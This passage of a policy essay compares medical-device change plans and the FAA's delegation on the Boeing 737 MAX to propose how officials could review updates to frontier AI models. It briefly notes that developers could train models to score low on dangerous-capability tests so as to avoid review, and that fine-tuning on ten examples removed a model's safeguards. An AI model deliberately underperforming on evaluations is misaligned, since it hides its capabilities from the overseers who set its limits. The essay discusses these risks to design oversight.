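The agency explained the idea in 2019 with a hypothetical alarm for intensive care. The software monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Nurses stop trusting an alarm after repeated false alarms, so the maker plans to retrain the software to produce fewer of them without missing more emergencies.

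Suppose the approved software catches 95% of emergencies, and 40% of its alarms are false. The maker retrains it on new patients and tests it on records that it kept out of the training:

| Result of retraining | What the maker can do |
| --- | --- |
| Catches 96%, with 30% of alarms false | Release the update without asking |
| Catches 93%, with 20% of alarms false | Not release it under the plan |
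| Can also predict emergencies 15 minutes ahead | Apply to the agency before claiming this |

The percentages are invented, but the last row comes from the agency's example. Predicting an emergency is a new use, and doctors might respond to a prediction differently than to an alarm, so the old approval doesn't cover it.

This is a programme approval with clear limits. One decision can cover years of updates, and officials see only changes that go beyond what they approved. The main weakness is that the maker decides whether an update meets the plan. The original approval can also be too lenient. Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

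Such a plan is much harder to write for an AI model, because the model has no single purpose and nobody can list everything it might do. A plan could still cover narrow changes, such as making a model cheaper to run or better at Portuguese, as long as its scores on dangerous tasks stay below agreed limits.

### What delegation missed on the Boeing 737 MAX

An agency can also let the developer's staff make some decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised manufacturers' employees to approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. Early in the project, the FAA handed 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

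The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, it worked only at high speed and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It could act repeatedly on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

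The inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents explaining the change, so an official could have reviewed a file carefully and still approved an outdated design. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that nobody at the FAA had received a complete account of MCAS, because the information was scattered across separate documents and groups.

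Boeing's staff also had divided loyalties. A House committee reported in 2020 that some employees acting for the FAA had known about safety concerns but not passed them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

There is still a strong case for delegation. Manufacturers' engineers know the design far better than visiting officials do. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department supported keeping the system in 2020, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under it. The FAA spent 110,000 hours on the 737 MAX, so more hours might not have helped unless they had gone to MCAS.

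In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened it. Manufacturers now have to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features. These changes are sensible because they address the failure to share information without requiring officials to inspect every part.

### Four ways to redesign model approval

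Amodei would hold back models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, and the executive order already uses a threshold for hacking. Sorting models into tiers by capability makes sense because most models don't need 3,000 hours of testing. But a fixed threshold will catch more models every year as methods spread, so the number of full reviews will grow. A model can also move up a tier without retraining if it gets better tools, so officials should test it with the best tools available and repeat the test when those improve. Keeping some test questions secret is reasonable because developers could otherwise train models to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score avoids review.

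Approving the developer's process is the only one of the four approaches that adds almost no work when a developer releases more versions. The accord takes this approach, except that no official approves anything. The 737 MAX shows that a good procedure on paper doesn't help if a change fails to reach the people who relied on the old description. A developer should therefore keep one current safety file for each model and alert every reviewer when a fact they relied on changes. Employees who act for the government need protection from their managers, and evaluators inside the company should be employed by another organization.

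**Changes that trigger a new review.** California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a report when they release a substantially modified model, but lets each developer explain how it decides what counts as substantial. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. European guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Computing power is easy to measure, but this threshold would miss the training on ten examples that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Changes in a model's scores on dangerous tasks and on tests of its safeguards are better triggers.

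Officials also have to compare each update with the last version they reviewed, not with the last version released. Suppose a rise of more than 5% in a hacking score triggers a review. Ten updates that each raise it by 4% would never do so, but together they raise it by

1.04^10 − 1 = 48%.

The companies that signed the accord are hiring their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. A public body could make the audits independent by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund. The auditors should pick versions of a model at random, without warning, and test what customers are actually using. Random checks would reveal a developer that often misclassifies its changes, but would probably miss a single catastrophic version.

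These methods work better together. The 50 testers with 5,760 decisions could divide their time like this:

| Work | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review of each new model | 24 | 1,500 | 36,000 |
| Approval of a plan for its later changes | 24 | 500 | 12,000 |
| Changes that trigger a new review | 288 (5%) | 60 | 17,280 |
| Random audits of other versions | 243 | 40 | 9,720 |

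This approach uses all 75,000 hours and gives the riskiest changes more than four times the 13 hours they would get from an even split. It would fail if developers hid changes that should trigger a review, or if 30% of changes triggered one instead of 5%. In that case the agency should slow new approvals instead of shortening reviews. It can slow approvals only if a release has to wait for its decision.

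### Delay, capture and secrecy

Developers' first complaint about binding review is that it would delay them. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Hayes and colleagues warn that even the 30-day window could delay businesses' access to new capabilities, which matters if they need a model to find flaws before attackers do. Giving trusted defenders early access reduces that harm. A wait that applies to every American developer doesn't change which of them is ahead, but it does help foreign competitors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Their slowness is a good argument against making officials approve every update, but a weaker one against making the few most capable new models wait.

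Capture is a more serious worry, and it could come from the government as well as from industry. Large developers can afford compliance staff and may shape the rules to suit themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start, since officials help choose which partners see a new model first. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a model that is good at breaking into computers endangers the public but is useful to the agency. The NSA should supply tests and expertise, but a body with no interest in using the model should decide whether it is safe to release. CAISI could do that if it had a permanent leader, enough staff and legal protection from White House pressure.

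Some secrecy is necessary because published test results might teach attackers which techniques work, and developers won't hand over a model if their rivals can learn how it works. Some federal officials have also questioned giving the government early access because foreign spies could target the models it holds. Secure testing at the developer's site would reduce that risk. But none of these concerns justifies hiding the procedure. The government could publish how many models it examined, how long each review took, how many reviews it left unfinished and how often developers made changes, while keeping the test questions and dangerous findings secret.
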